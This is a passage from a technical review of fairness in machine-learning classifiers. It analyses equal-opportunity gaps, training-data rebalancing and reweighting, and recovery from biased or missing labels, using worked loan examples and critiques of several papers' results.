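The construction gives both groups a true positive rate of 84% among real applicants, but the lender now approves half of group 1's defaulters. For group 1, the rule is right about 84% of the time in the ideal world and about 67% of the time among real applicants, and the lender's losses depend on the second figure.

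Sharma and colleagues object instead that Chernoff information is an approximation, so equal separability doesn't translate easily into equal true positive rates, and that nobody knows an efficient way to solve the general search Dutta and colleagues propose. Sharma and colleagues' own conditions are exact for normal distributions. In the table, though, only the older construction produces a model that is fair to the people it will be used on.

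The argument that accuracy on real data misleads is strongest when the labels are wrong, because a model can then look inaccurate for making correct predictions. Dutta and colleagues assume the labels are correct, which makes the loss of accuracy harder to dismiss. If a borrower defaults, the default is real even if it wouldn't have happened in the ideal world. They acknowledge that many distributions can meet their requirements, so the theory doesn't identify the right ideal world. In the one used for the exam example, the disadvantaged group's unqualified students do *worse* than they do in reality. It is hard to see why removing past discrimination would have that effect.

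Their practical proposal, which avoids these problems, is to collect more features, as Chen and colleagues also recommend. They prove that a new feature makes a group more separable exactly when it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. In the second loan case, suppose that rent records are available for group 1, and that repayers and defaulters differ on them by 1.73 standard deviations. Also suppose that the records are independent of the existing feature among people with the same label. Together the two features separate repayers from defaulters by √(1² + 1.73²), or 2 standard deviations, the same as in group 0. This closes the gap and lowers group 1's error from 31% to 16%, and nobody in group 0 loses a loan.

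Asking only disadvantaged people for more information could burden them unfairly. Dutta and colleagues reply that applicants for a loan or a job often want the chance to provide it, and that an institution can collect the same features from everyone. Collecting them from everyone may leave some of the gap, however. For example, if the rent records were equally informative about group 0, its true positive rate would rise to 91%, leaving a gap of about 7 points instead of 15.

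### Estimating the best attainable trade-off

A lender can also estimate how much accuracy it would lose by satisfying equal opportunity on its real population, without changing anyone's features. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that needs only each person's group and "soft label" (the probability that their label is positive), and doesn't require training a new model.

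The method relies on a known result about group-aware models. For any permitted gap, the model with the lowest error uses one threshold per group, and a single number λ determines both. For equal opportunity, the thresholds are

1/(2 − λ/π) for the group with the higher true positive rate, and
1/(2 + λ/π) for the other,

where π is the share of the whole population who are in that group and have a positive label. For the lender, π is 0.30 for group 0 and 0.08 for group 1. Setting λ to zero gives the usual 50% for both, and raising it makes the lender stricter with group 0 and more lenient with group 1. Under the bell-curve assumptions the results are:

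| λ | Threshold, group 0 / group 1 | Equal-opportunity gap | Errors per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 22 points | 140 |
| 0.058 | 55% / 37% | 10 points | 143 |
| 0.116 | 62% / 29% | 0 | 152 |

Removing more than half of the gap adds about 3 errors per 1,000 applicants, and removing the rest adds about 8 more. Equal opportunity would add no errors on an ideal distribution, because the gap would already be zero at λ = 0.

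Soft labels are enough to estimate both columns of results. Three applicants with repayment chances of 90%, 60% and 30% include 1.8 repayers on average. Approving the first two applicants approves 1.5 repayers on average, so the estimated true positive rate is 1.5/1.8, or 83%. The expected number of errors is 0.1 + 0.4 for the two approvals plus 0.3 for the refusal, or 0.8 in total. The method sets the thresholds on one part of the data and estimates the error and the gap on another. It finds the value of λ that gives the desired gap by repeatedly halving the range of λ.

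Sharma, Koç and colleagues prove that these estimates approach the true values as the data grows, provided the soft labels are correct. This happens more slowly when cells are small: for a fixed λ, the number of records that guarantees a given precision in the equal-opportunity threshold grows with the fourth power of 1/π, so a cell half the size can need 16 times as many. The guarantees apply only to values of λ chosen in advance, and the paper leaves open how to extend them to a search that uses the data to pick each value.

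The tests used simulated bell curves, photographs with soft labels averaged from many people's judgements, and the Adult census data on incomes. Over five runs, the estimated equal-opportunity curve had lower error than the curves of all three competing fairness methods, and varied least. For demographic parity, another method, MIFPO, usually gave an even lower curve. According to the paper, MIFPO calculates its own lower limit, which it may be impossible for any classifier to reach.

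A low curve doesn't show on its own that the estimate is right, because an over-optimistic estimate would also lie below the competitors. The simulated data are a sound test because their true probabilities are known. On the census data, the soft labels came from a logistic regression, so the curve can be wrong wherever that model's probabilities are wrong. The estimate also assumes that the lender may use group membership in its decisions. A lender that may not use it can't beat the true curve for group-aware models, and could do much worse.

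## How imbalance shifts the decisions of a model that cannot see the group

A lender that may not use group membership has to apply one rule to everybody. The most accurate rule depends on how many people from each cell are in the training data, so rebalancing the data changes the decisions for both groups. Ma and colleagues work out which way the decisions shift and when this narrows the equal-opportunity gap.

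### One cut-off for two groups

In the bell-curve version of the loan example, a group-blind model has no gap because repayers in both groups have the same features. Imbalance can produce a gap in a group-blind model only if repayers in the two groups have different features.

Suppose everyone in group 1 scores one unit lower, perhaps because the credit bureau doesn't record their rent. Repayers then average 2 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, defaulters average 0 and −1 respectively, and the standard deviation is always 1. The table gives the most accurate single cut-off for each of four training files and its results on the real 1,000 applicants.

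| Training file | Cut-off | Repayers approved, group 0 / group 1 | Gap | Errors per 1,000 real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 86% / 53% | 32.8 points | 142 |
| Equal group sizes | 0.89 | 87% / 54% | 32.3 points | 142 |
| Repayers added to group 1 until both base rates are 50% | 0.48 | 94% / 70% | 23.7 points | 160 |
| Fully balanced | 0.50 | 93% / 69% | 24.2 points | 159 |

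Equalising the base rates narrows the gap much more than equalising the group sizes, but neither comes close to removing it. A group-aware model trained on the fully balanced file would use cut-offs of 1 and 0 for the two groups and approve 84% of repayers in each.

### Unequal base rates

When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best model approves an applicant if the log-odds of repayment are above zero. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of repaying to the chance of defaulting.

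In the original file the odds of repayment are 1 in group 0 (300 to 300) and 0.25 in group 1 (80 to 320). The ratio of the two, OR, is 4. Equalising the base rates by adding repayers to group 1 raises their number from 80 to 320, so each of them now counts four times. Take all the people with some particular features, and let w be group 1's share of the repayers among them. The weight of those repayers grows by a factor of (1 − w) + 4w, or 1 + 3w, while the weight of the defaulters stays the same. The log-odds therefore rise by

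log(1 + (OR − 1)w).

Where all the repayers come from group 1, the log-odds of repaying rise by log 4, or 1.39, which is enough to lift a 20% chance of repaying to 50%. Where a quarter of them do, the rise is log 1.75, or 0.56, and only people who already had at least a 36% chance reach 50%. Where none do, the log-odds stay the same.

The rise is never negative, so adding repayers to group 1 can only add approvals. It narrows the gap if group 1's repayers gain more of those approvals, relative to their number, than group 0's do. Theorem 1 makes three main assumptions to ensure this:

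- Just below the old cut-off, group 1's share of the repayers exceeds its share of all repayers, s, by at least κ.
- Group 0 still has the higher true positive rate after balancing, so the change doesn't overshoot.
- Enough repayers lie just below the cut-off. A rise of h in the log-odds must carry at least a fraction c·h of all repayers across it.

Let F be the share of all repayers whom the new rule approves and the old one refused. Group 1's true positive rate rises by at least F(s + κ)/s, and group 0's by at most F(1 − s − κ)/(1 − s). The difference between these is Fκ/(s(1 − s)), which gives the theorem:

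reduction in the gap ≥ κc/(s(1 − s)) · log(1 + (OR − 1)(s + κ)).

In the example with lower scores for group 1, s is 0.21, κ is 0.11 and c is about 0.10. The theorem guarantees that the gap shrinks by at least 4.6 points, and it actually shrinks by 9.1. If the two groups' repayers had the same features, there would be no gap to reduce, and κ and the guaranteed reduction would both be zero.

### Unequal group sizes

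Theorem 2 keeps each group's base rate and features fixed and changes only the groups' relative sizes. As group 1's share of the file increases, the log-odds at features x change at the rate

g₀(x) · g₁(x) · (η₁(x) − η₀(x)) / (q₁(x) · q₀(x)).

g₀ and g₁ measure how common the features are in each group, and η₀ and η₁ are the chances that people with those features repay in each group. In the denominator, q₁ and q₀ measure how common repayers and defaulters with those features are in the whole file. Everything except η₁ − η₀ is positive, so a larger group 1 makes the lender more lenient only towards people whose features are a better sign of repayment in group 1 than in group 0.

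The theorem assumes that this rate is at least some positive number c′ just below the cut-off, along with versions of the three assumptions above. If group 0 makes up a share α of the file, and α is more than half, then equalising the group sizes reduces the gap by at least

κcc′/(s(1 − s)) · (α − ½).

A lower base rate of repayment in group 1 works against this. If repayers have the same distribution of features in both groups, and so do defaulters, then people with any given set of features are less likely to repay if they are in group 1. Enlarging group 1 would then make the lender stricter with everyone.

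When group 1's scores are one unit lower, the assumption holds. An applicant at the original cut-off has a 61% chance of repaying in group 1 and a 46% chance in group 0, because the same score indicates a stronger applicant in a group that scores lower. But equalising the group sizes only raises group 1's share from 40% to 50%, and the gap shrinks by half a point. For a model fitted to plenty of data, underrepresentation can explain poor treatment of a small group only where η₁ is above η₀.

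### When full balancing is guaranteed to help

Full balancing can be split into three steps, which equalise the base rates, then the group sizes, then the numbers of repayers and defaulters. The changes in the log-odds add up. Theorem 3 says that the gap falls by at least

κc/(s(1 − s)) · [log(1 + (OR − 1)(s + κ)) + c′(α₁ − ½) + log(1/ρ₀)] − C√ε.

Group 0's share of the file after the first step is α₁, its odds of repayment are ρ₀, and ε measures how far the added records are from real ones. The gap strictly narrows whenever the first part exceeds C√ε.

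Besides the assumptions near the cut-off, the theorem requires group 0 to have the higher base rate, and that rate to be no more than 50%. It also requires α₁ to be more than half, which means that group 0 must contain most of the defaulters. In the loan example, group 0 has 300 of the 620 defaulters, or 48%, so the theorem doesn't apply. Full balancing still narrows the gap in the table, which is possible because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The theorem also excludes Ma and colleagues' main simulation, where the share is exactly half.

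The penalty for imperfect synthetic records is large. C is 8√M, where M is chosen so that, for every t, at most a fraction Mt of the people in any cell have a chance of repaying within t of 50%. Since everyone's chance lies within 0.5 of 50%, M must be at least 2 and C at least 11.3. To keep the penalty below 5 points, ε has to be below 0.00002. Fully balancing the loan file up to its largest cell requires 240 artificial repayers in group 1, who would make up 19% of the result. Even if every other record were perfect, the distribution of these artificial repayers would have to be within a total variation distance of about 0.0001 of the distribution of real ones. No generator could learn the distribution that precisely from 80 people. The theorem therefore proves that full balancing helps when the added records are almost perfect, but it gives little guarantee for the generators that people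 use.

Reweighting adds no artificial records, so it avoids this penalty. It has the same effect as adding perfect synthetic records if data is unlimited, but when data is limited, a good generator may fill in combinations of features that the real records happen to lack.

Theorem 4 shows that the best classifier for the synthetic balanced data has an error within 2ε of the lowest possible on a perfectly balanced population, where all four cells are equal. This bound is much more forgiving, but it applies only to such a population. For the real applicants in the table above, full balancing raises the number of errors from 142 to 159 per 1,000.

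### What more data can and can't do

These theorems describe the best possible classifier, whereas a lender has one trained on n real records. Theorem 5 compares the trained model's gap with that of the best model of the same type under perfect balancing. For a fixed number of parameters, the difference is at most of order

√(log n / n) + generator error.

Theorem 6 shows that no procedure can do better than 1/√n across all the populations the theorem covers, so the rate is the best possible apart from the logarithm. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many records. The logarithm appears because the same records train both the generator and the classifier. Splitting the records between the two would remove the logarithm.

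The proof of the lower bound slightly alters the features of one group's defaulters and leaves the repayers unchanged. This shifts the best cut-off and therefore the true positive rates. If the alteration is smaller than about 1/√n, nobody can reliably detect it from n records. Balancing the numbers of repayers is therefore not enough to determine how a blind model treats them, because that also depends on the defaulters' features.

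As the lender collects more data, its gap approaches the best balanced model's gap, which need not be zero. If group 1's scores are one unit lower, for example, the gap settles at 24 points, and data from more applicants won't remove it.

### Adding unequal numbers of records

Equal cell sizes don't necessarily give the fairest model, so the paper proposes searching for a better mix. Its method, Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA), starts with no artificial records and never deletes real ones. At each step it tries several changes, each to the number of artificial records added to one cell. It retrains the model for each change and measures the gap and the error on held-out real records. It discards any change that raises the error too far above the original model's, then keeps the remaining change with the smallest gap. It stops when no change reduces the gap enough.

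Theorem 7 bounds the distance between the mix that ACASA selects and the fairest mix within the accuracy limit. The bound shrinks with more data, better generators and a finer search. But the proof assumes that the gap curves upwards in every direction around a single best mix. According to the paper's appendix, this can't happen with perfect generators. Increasing every cell in proportion leaves the gap unchanged, so many mixes would be equally good. A second result replaces this assumption with a condition that rules out places where the search could get stuck.

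The main simulation had 15 features and a training file of 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group B. All models were logistic regressions, and the results are averages over 200 runs. SMOTE creates an artificial record by picking a point between a real record and one of its near neighbours. ADASYN is a variant that focuses on hard-to-classify cases.

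| Training data | Equal-opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.280 | 61.9% |
| Fully balanced by reweighting | 0.236 | 73.5% |
| Fully balanced with SMOTE | 0.214 | 75.6% |
| Fully balanced with ADASYN | 0.206 | 75.8% |
| ACASA with reweighting | 0.167 | 73.1% |
| ACASA with SMOTE | 0.145 | 75.3% |
| ACASA with ADASYN | 0.153 | 75.2% |

Full balancing removed between a sixth and a quarter of the gap, and the unequal mixes removed between 40% and 48%. The jump in accuracy was measured on a test set with 5,000 people in every cell, the same balance as the fully balanced training data, so we can't tell from it whether accuracy rose or fell on a population with the original proportions.

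SMOTE did better than reweighting even though the theorems don't cover it. The artificial records it creates all lie on lines between real ones, so if the real distribution is continuous, the distribution of the artificial records can be at the maximum distance from it by the paper's measure.

Two further simulations varied one kind of imbalance at a time. When group B's positives became scarcer, the original model's gap first grew and then shrank, because the model began to classify positives in both groups as negative. A small gap can therefore be a symptom of extreme imbalance. When group B itself became scarcer, the gap generally grew. At the most extreme imbalance in both simulations, where the smallest cell had only 30 people, the results of balancing became unstable.

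For real data, Ma and colleagues used the COMPAS records from Florida, with sex as the group and 100 random splits. The positive label is reoffending, so the gap is the difference in how often the model identifies men and women who reoffend, not in how often they receive a favourable decision. Full balancing narrowed the gap whether it used reweighting, SMOTE or a diffusion model, and ACASA narrowed it further, mostly in its first step. The paper gives these results only in charts.

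It then added a separate threshold for each group to bring the gap under a set limit. After that, full balancing was sometimes less accurate than leaving the data unchanged, while ACASA was more accurate than both. A lender that can't see applicants' groups couldn't apply these separate thresholds.

### What one-to-one classes guarantee

A simpler rule is to weight the records so that positives and negatives count equally within each group. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) explains the effect of this weighting on a logistic regression that includes the group as an input.

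Such a model has an adjustable constant for each group, and fitting that constant makes the group's average score equal its weighted base rate. If the weighted base rate is 50% in every group, the average score among repayers and the average score among defaulters add up to 1 in every group, which the paper treats as a partial form of equalized odds.

The guarantee can hold even when repayers in the two groups get different average scores. For example, repayers could average 0.9 and defaulters 0.1 in one group, while repayers average 0.7 and defaulters 0.3 in the other. The guarantee also covers only average scores on the training data, not yes-or-no decisions about new people. A group-blind model has just one constant, so its scores only have to balance in total across both groups.

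The paper also proves that a model of this kind can give repayers the same average score in every group, and do the same for defaulters, only if the weighted base rates are equal. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing method, which leaves the overall share of positives unchanged, also meets this condition, but it doesn't guarantee equal sums unless that share is 50%.

Yu and colleagues tested the methods on eight datasets, using 30 random splits of each. The table gives the median gap in true positive rates on the test data, followed by accuracy. Where a dataset had two protected attributes, the gap is the largest between any two combinations of them.

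| Dataset | No treatment | Reweighing | FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.19, 85% | 0.17, 84% | 0.08, 81% |
| COMPAS | 0.23, 67% | 0.11, 67% | 0.07, 66% |
| Heart disease | 0.11, 83% | 0.09, 84% | 0.09, 83% |
| Bank marketing | 0.13, 90% | 0.09, 90% | 0.07, 84% |
| German credit | 0.25, 76% | 0.12, 75% | 0.21, 72% |
| Credit-card default | 0.04, 81% | 0.01, 81% | 0.17, 69% |
| Students, Portuguese | 0.04, 92% | 0.02, 91% | 0.04, 89% |
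| Students, mathematics | 0.05, 91% | 0.03, 91% | 0.03, 91% |

Reweighing lowered the median gap on all eight datasets and never reduced accuracy by more than about one point. FairBalance lowered the gap on six, sometimes by much more, but it reduced accuracy more. The paper recommends FairBalance partly because it ranked first or tied for first on every dataset at keeping the sum of the average score for positives and the average score for negatives equal across groups. Someone who cares about equal opportunity would have reason to prefer reweighing on both credit datasets.

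On the credit-card data, FairBalance made the gap four times as large and lowered accuracy by 12 points. The gap in *average scores* fell from 0.08 to 0.02, and the model ranked people about as well as before, but the 50% threshold now sat at a different point in the distribution of scores. Most clients in this dataset don't default, so the untreated model probably approved nearly all the good payers in every group, which left little room for a gap. One-to-one weights lower the scores, so the threshold probably falls in the middle of the distribution, where a small difference in scores puts many more people from one group on the wrong side. A version that also gave every group the same total weight did about as badly, with a gap of 0.16 and an accuracy of 68%.

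### When both labels and groups are scarce

Fraud detection has extreme imbalance of both kinds. *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) used a million artificial bank records modelled on real ones. In the 900,000 training records, 1.1% were fraudulent and 4.3% belonged to people aged 50 or over. Only 1,332 were fraudulent and belonged to someone in that age group.

When only the age groups were balanced, logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine all labelled every record as honest, so they detected no fraud despite being 99% accurate. When half of the training records were fraudulent, the same models did detect fraud, and balancing the age groups as well made little difference. The random forest flagged older people at 1.19 times the rate for younger people with only the labels balanced, and at 1.22 times with both balanced. For logistic regression,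 the ratios were 1.31 and 1.20.

These ratios compare how often the model flags each group, so they are closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity. They are also unreliable evidence about real use. The paper reports that its test data kept the original 1.1% fraud rate. On such data, a model that catches 76% of fraud with 76% accuracy would have a precision of about 3%, but the paper reports 77% for logistic regression. That figure is possible only if the test data were balanced too.

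Like Ma and colleagues, Yalcin and colleagues conclude that equal proportions aren't generally best, and they search for better ones. The preferred mix varied widely between models. For logistic regression, it kept fraud as rare as in the original data and made it equally common in both age groups. For the random forest, it made half the records fraudulent and left the age groups almost as they were. But they tested each mix on data with that same mix, so a mix could score better because its test data was easier. ACASA avoids this problem by testing every mix on the same real records.

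### The price of a fair training distribution

In *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) try to calculate in advance how much fair weights will reduce a classifier's performance. Boosting builds a classifier from many weak rules, each only a little better than guessing. In each round, the standard algorithm, AdaBoost, gives more weight to the records that the rules so far get wrong, then trains another rule on the reweighted data. Before training each rule, the new method, FairProj, adjusts those weights only as much as needed to give the positives in each group nearly the same total weight.

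A weak rule's "edge" is the amount by which its error is below 50%. If a rule has edge γ on the fair weights, its edge on AdaBoost's own weights is at least γ − δ, where

δ = √(KL divergence between the two sets of weights / 2).

The paper calls δ the fairness cost. As long as γ is larger than δ in every round, the classifier's training error is at most exp(−2 Σ(γ − δ)²), summed over the rounds. Making the weights fairer increases δ and slows learning.

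On the Adult income data, however, γ averaged 0.133 and δ averaged 0.326, so the condition failed and the theorem gave no guarantee. The rules' edge on AdaBoost's weights averaged 0.131, so the actual loss from fairness was about 0.002, far less than δ had estimated.

Asiaee and Aryan state that their constraint applies to the training weights and doesn't guarantee a fair classifier. When they tested it on ten random splits of each dataset, it helped on some datasets but not others.

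| Dataset and group | AdaBoost: gap, accuracy | Reweighing: gap, accuracy | FairProj: gap, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.185, 85.4% | 0.115, 85.3% | 0.043, 81.1% |
| German credit, sex | 0.097, 74.5% | 0.057, 74.9% | 0.046, 73.3% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.188, 66.9% | 0.179, 66.2% | 0.188, 66.9% |

For these figures, FairProj let the weights of the two groups' positives differ by up to 25% of the total. On Adult, it stopped after 10 rounds because its rules were no longer useful on AdaBoost's weights, while AdaBoost ran for 100. Some of the change in the gap may therefore come from FairProj's much smaller model, and the paper doesn't compare FairProj with AdaBoost stopped after 10 rounds.

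A method that constrains the predictions directly had an equal opportunity gap of zero on every split of Adult and German credit. Its accuracy was 76.1% on Adult and 70.0% on German credit, about what a model would score by giving everyone the more common label. This is probably another case of a useless classifier satisfying equal opportunity.

On COMPAS, the weights already met the 25% limit, so FairProj changed nothing. Tightening the limit to 10% lowered the gap only to 0.169. Reweighing barely helped either, whereas in Yu and colleagues' experiments it halved the COMPAS gap, from 0.23 to 0.11. The comparison is rough because the two studies selected different records and defined the groups differently. But Yu and colleagues' model had sex and race as inputs and could adjust its scores separately for each group. The weak rules, as Asiaee and Aryan define them, use only the other features,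 which they suggest may be too closely tied to race for reweighting to achieve much.

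## Training data with wrong labels or missing positives

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the lender's file records correctly who repaid, and that the repayers in it are a fair sample of each group's repayers. Both assumptions often fail. The file might record some of one group's repaid loans as defaults, or leave out many of that group's repayers. Whether balancing then helps depends on how the errors arose, which the counts of groups and labels don't show.

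### A file that lacks most of one group's repayers

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, start with a population where the most accurate classifier is also fair. It approves the same share, p, of each group. Each applicant's true label differs from the classifier's decision with the same probability, η, in both groups, so the base rates are equal. Bias then affects only group 1's records. Each repayer in that group stays in the data with probability β₊ and each defaulter with probability β₋. Each remaining repayer is then recorded as a defaulter with probability ν.

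In their illustration, η is 1/3 and the file keeps a third of group 1's repayers. Suppose there are 1,080 applicants, a third of them in group 1. The best classifier approves half of each group, the "strong" applicants, and rejects the other half, the "weak" ones.

| Applicants | Repay / default in reality | Repay / default in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, strong | 240 / 120 | 240 / 120 |
| Group 0, weak | 120 / 240 | 120 / 240 |
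| Group 1, strong | 120 / 60 | 40 / 60 |
| Group 1, weak | 60 / 120 | 20 / 120 |

Among group 1's strong applicants, the weight of repayers falls from 2/3 to 2/9, while the weight of defaulters stays at 1/3. The most accurate rule on this file therefore refuses everyone in group 1. It makes 60 mistakes on that group's records, compared with 80 for the rule that is most accurate on real applicants. Among real applicants, it approves two thirds of group 0's repayers and none of group 1's, a gap of 67 percentage points.

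The damage depends on noise. If η were zero, every strong applicant would repay, so defaulters could not outnumber the remaining repayers in that group.

### How an equal-opportunity constraint repairs the damage

Suppose the lender instead looks for the most accurate rule among those that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased file. The truly best rule qualifies because it approves two-thirds of recorded repayers in each group (240 of 360 in group 0 and 40 of 60 in group 1). Removing or relabelling repayers at random shrinks both numbers in group 1 by the same factor, as reweighting a cell does, so the fraction approved stays the same.

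The lender can now refuse everyone in group 1 only if it also refuses everyone in group 0, and refusing both groups makes 420 mistakes on the file. Approving everyone makes 540. The truly best rule makes 320, so the lender finds it despite the missing records, and without knowing how many are missing.

Theorem 4.1 generalises this. A rule can depart from the best one by refusing strong applicants or approving weak ones. If it does both within a group, the lender can undo some of each without changing the true positive rate, and the number of mistakes on the file falls. That leaves departures in one direction only, which must be equally large in both groups for the true positive rates to match. The number of mistakes changes linearly with the size of the departure, so the best permitted rule is one of three: the truly best rule, refusing everyone, or approving everyone. With r for group 1's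 share of the population, the truly best rule wins if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first inequality rules out refusing everyone, and the second rules out approving everyone. In the example, the left side of the first is 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × (2/9 − 1/3), or 0.185. This equals the 100 mistakes the lender avoids by not refusing everyone, divided by the 540 strong applicants. The left side of the second is 0.407.

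If group 1 is at most a third of the population and η is below 1/4, both inequalities hold no matter how many of its repayers are missing or mislabelled, as long as some correctly labelled ones remain. But the theorem assumes unlimited data, and a lender with only a handful of recorded repayers in group 1 couldn't measure their approval rate reliably.

### Comparing the constraint with reweighting

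Blum and Stangl also considered equalized odds, demographic parity, and reweighting group 1's positives until its base rate matches group 0's. The table shows whether three of these repairs recover the truly best rule. The two constraints succeed only when inequalities like those above hold.

| Repair | Repayers missing | Repayers recorded as defaulters | Both kinds of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
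| Equalized-odds constraint | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting to equal base rates | Yes | Yes | Not always |

Suppose the file contains everyone but records two thirds of group 1's repayers as defaulters, so that it shows 40 repayers and 140 defaulters among the strong applicants, and 20 and 160 among the weak. The rule that is best on the true labels then appears to approve 47% of group 1's defaulters and 33% of group 0's, so an equalized-odds constraint excludes it. Reweighting recovers this rule by counting each recorded repayer in group 1 five times. The weighted counts are 200 repayers to 140 defaulters among the strong applicants, and 100 to 160 among the weak.

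Demographic parity fails when repayers are missing, because the truly best rule approves 50% of group 0's records but only 100 of group 1's 240 (about 42%). Relabelling removes nobody from the file, so that rule still approves half of each group. In the relabelling example, the truly best rule makes 400 mistakes on the file, compared with 420 for refusing everyone, so a demographic-parity constraint would recover it. Blum and Stangl therefore seem too pessimistic when they write that demographic parity has similar limitations under relabelling. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) derives conditions for recovery under demographic parity, and this example meets them.

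Reweighting can fail when the training data has both missing examples and wrong labels, because their effects on the base rate can cancel out. Suppose the features predict repayment perfectly, and a quarter of each group repays. Group 1 has 60 repayers and 180 defaulters, but the training data includes only 60 of the defaulters and records half of the repayers as defaulters. It therefore has 30 recorded repayers among 120 people, which is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. The 60 real repayers are recorded as 30 repayers and 30 defaulters, so approving them all produces as many errors against the recorded labels as refusing them all.

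Suppose the bias is slightly greater, so that the file mislabels 36 of the 60 repayers and contains 36 defaulters. The recorded base rate is 24 out of 96, again 25%, but the most accurate rule now refuses everyone in group 1, and the gap among real applicants is 100 points. An engineer who checked only the base rates would find nothing wrong. An equal-opportunity constraint would still recover the truly best rule unless group 1 made up at least five sixths of the population.

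### If the base rates really differ

These recoveries rely heavily on the assumption that the groups have equal base rates. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this won't always be realistic, but they defend it for some crimes, where arrest rates differ greatly between groups that offend at similar rates.

In the original loan example, the file has 80 repayers and 320 defaulters in group 1. It would look the same if the group really had 320 repayers and the file had lost three quarters of them at random. In that case, under the bell-curve assumptions, weighting the data to raise the recorded base rate to 50% would lower the model's error on real group 1 applicants from 21% to 16%. If 20% is the true base rate, the same weights raise the error from 11% to 16%. The gap closes either way, but the lender can't tell from the file whether balancing makes the model more or less accurate for group 1.

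An equal-opportunity constraint can't recover the most accurate classifier if that classifier has different true positive rates across groups, as it does in the original loan example. But Sharma and Deshpande show that this kind of bias leaves every classifier's true positive rates unchanged. A rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data therefore also satisfies it on the real population, though it may not be the most accurate such rule.

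### If the errors depend on the features

Even that guarantee holds only if the errors are random within each cell. Suppose group 1's strongest customers tend to borrow from another bank, so the file contains only 30 of the group's 120 strong repayers and 30 of its 60 weak ones from the earlier example. That still leaves 60 repayers, as before, but the truly best rule now appears to approve only 50% of group 1's repayers, compared with 67% of group 0's. The constraint therefore excludes this rule, even though it is fair to real applicants.

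Sharma and Deshpande still assume that errors are random but relax other assumptions. They observe that this bias changes each person's apparent chance of repaying but not how people rank within their group. In the example with two thirds of repayers missing, the apparent chance falls from 67% to 40% for a strong applicant in group 1 and from 33% to 14% for a weak one. Only the 50% threshold is now wrong, so a constraint that moves it to anywhere between 14% and 40% restores the correct decisions.

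This works so well in Blum and Stangl's population because nobody's true chance lies between 33% and 67%. Sharma and Deshpande extend the result to populations where the noise varies between people but is always at most some δ below one half. The base rates must still be equal, and the inequalities are the same with δ in place of η. They also prove that when the noise is uniform, the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.

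Real applicants can have any chance from 0% to 100%, so the next extension lets the model abstain. If δ is 25%, the best abstaining classifier makes no prediction for anyone with a chance between 25% and 75%. If that classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the remaining people and the inequalities hold, the constrained rule learned from the biased file makes the same decisions about them. Under the bell-curve assumptions, however, about 27% of group 0 falls in the abstention range, and the theorem does not cover these borderline people, for whom the threshold matters most.

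A further theorem covers any type of model and any distribution of features, but it allows much less bias. The best classifier must satisfy equal opportunity and remain best when the repayment chances change by a small amount that depends on ε. The file must also keep group 1's repayers and defaulters at rates within a factor of 1 ± ε of each other. With ε at 0.05, a file that had lost two thirds of one group's repayers and none of its defaulters would be far from meeting this condition.

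### Finding weights for biased labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, model label bias so that errors can depend on the features. They assume that the true labels are fair and that the labeler tries to be accurate but is biased against a group. The recorded labels are then the closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence, among all labels with a given amount of unfairness.

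Under this assumption, the true chance of each label is proportional to the recorded chance multiplied by an exponential factor of known form. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the recorded labels with suitable weights is equivalent to using the true labels, except that the weights change how common different applicants are.

The lender doesn't know the right weights, so the algorithm searches for them. It trains a model, measures the unfairness, gives more weight to the disadvantaged group's positive examples and less to its negative ones, and trains again. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing instead calculates weights from the number of people with each combination of group and recorded label. For equal opportunity, the exact weights depend on the unknown true labels, so the algorithm approximates the weights using only each person's group and recorded label.

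The table gives the violation of equal opportunity on test data, followed by the error rate. The middle column shows results when the model's output is adjusted after training.

| Dataset | No treatment | Adjusted after training | Jiang and Nachum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.145, 9.4% | 0.051, 9.6% | 0.043, 9.5% |
| COMPAS | 0.237, 31.5% | 0.026, 31.6% | 0.077, 33.6% |
| Communities and crime | 0.551, 11.6% | 0.058, 17.6% | 0.083, 26.9% |
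| German credit | 0.112, 24.9% | 0.092, 24.5% | 0.066, 25.5% |
| Adult (income) | 0.120, 14.2% | 0.017, 14.4% | 0.009, 14.5% |

The new weights reduced the violation on every dataset, but adjusting the output did better on two of the five, with much lower error on one of them. These experiments can't show whether the method recovers the truth, because they score the models on recorded labels, which the theory assumes to be biased.

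Jiang and Nachum also ran an experiment on handwritten digits, where the true labels were known. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". Ordinary training then reached 88.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, the new method reached 96.2%, and training on the true labels reached 97.9%. But they gave the method the true proportion of twos, 10%. That is like a lender knowing group 1's true base rate, which is often what people dispute.

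### When somebody chooses which records to corrupt

Even a few errors can do lasting harm if an adversary chooses them, whereas random errors can be reparable even when there are many. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) suppose that an adversary gains control of each record with probability α. The adversary knows the population and the learning algorithm, and can replace those records with anything.

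They prove that for every learning algorithm there is some population and some adversary for which, at least half the time, the equal-opportunity gap exceeds that of a better available classifier by at least

α / (2(1 − α)P),

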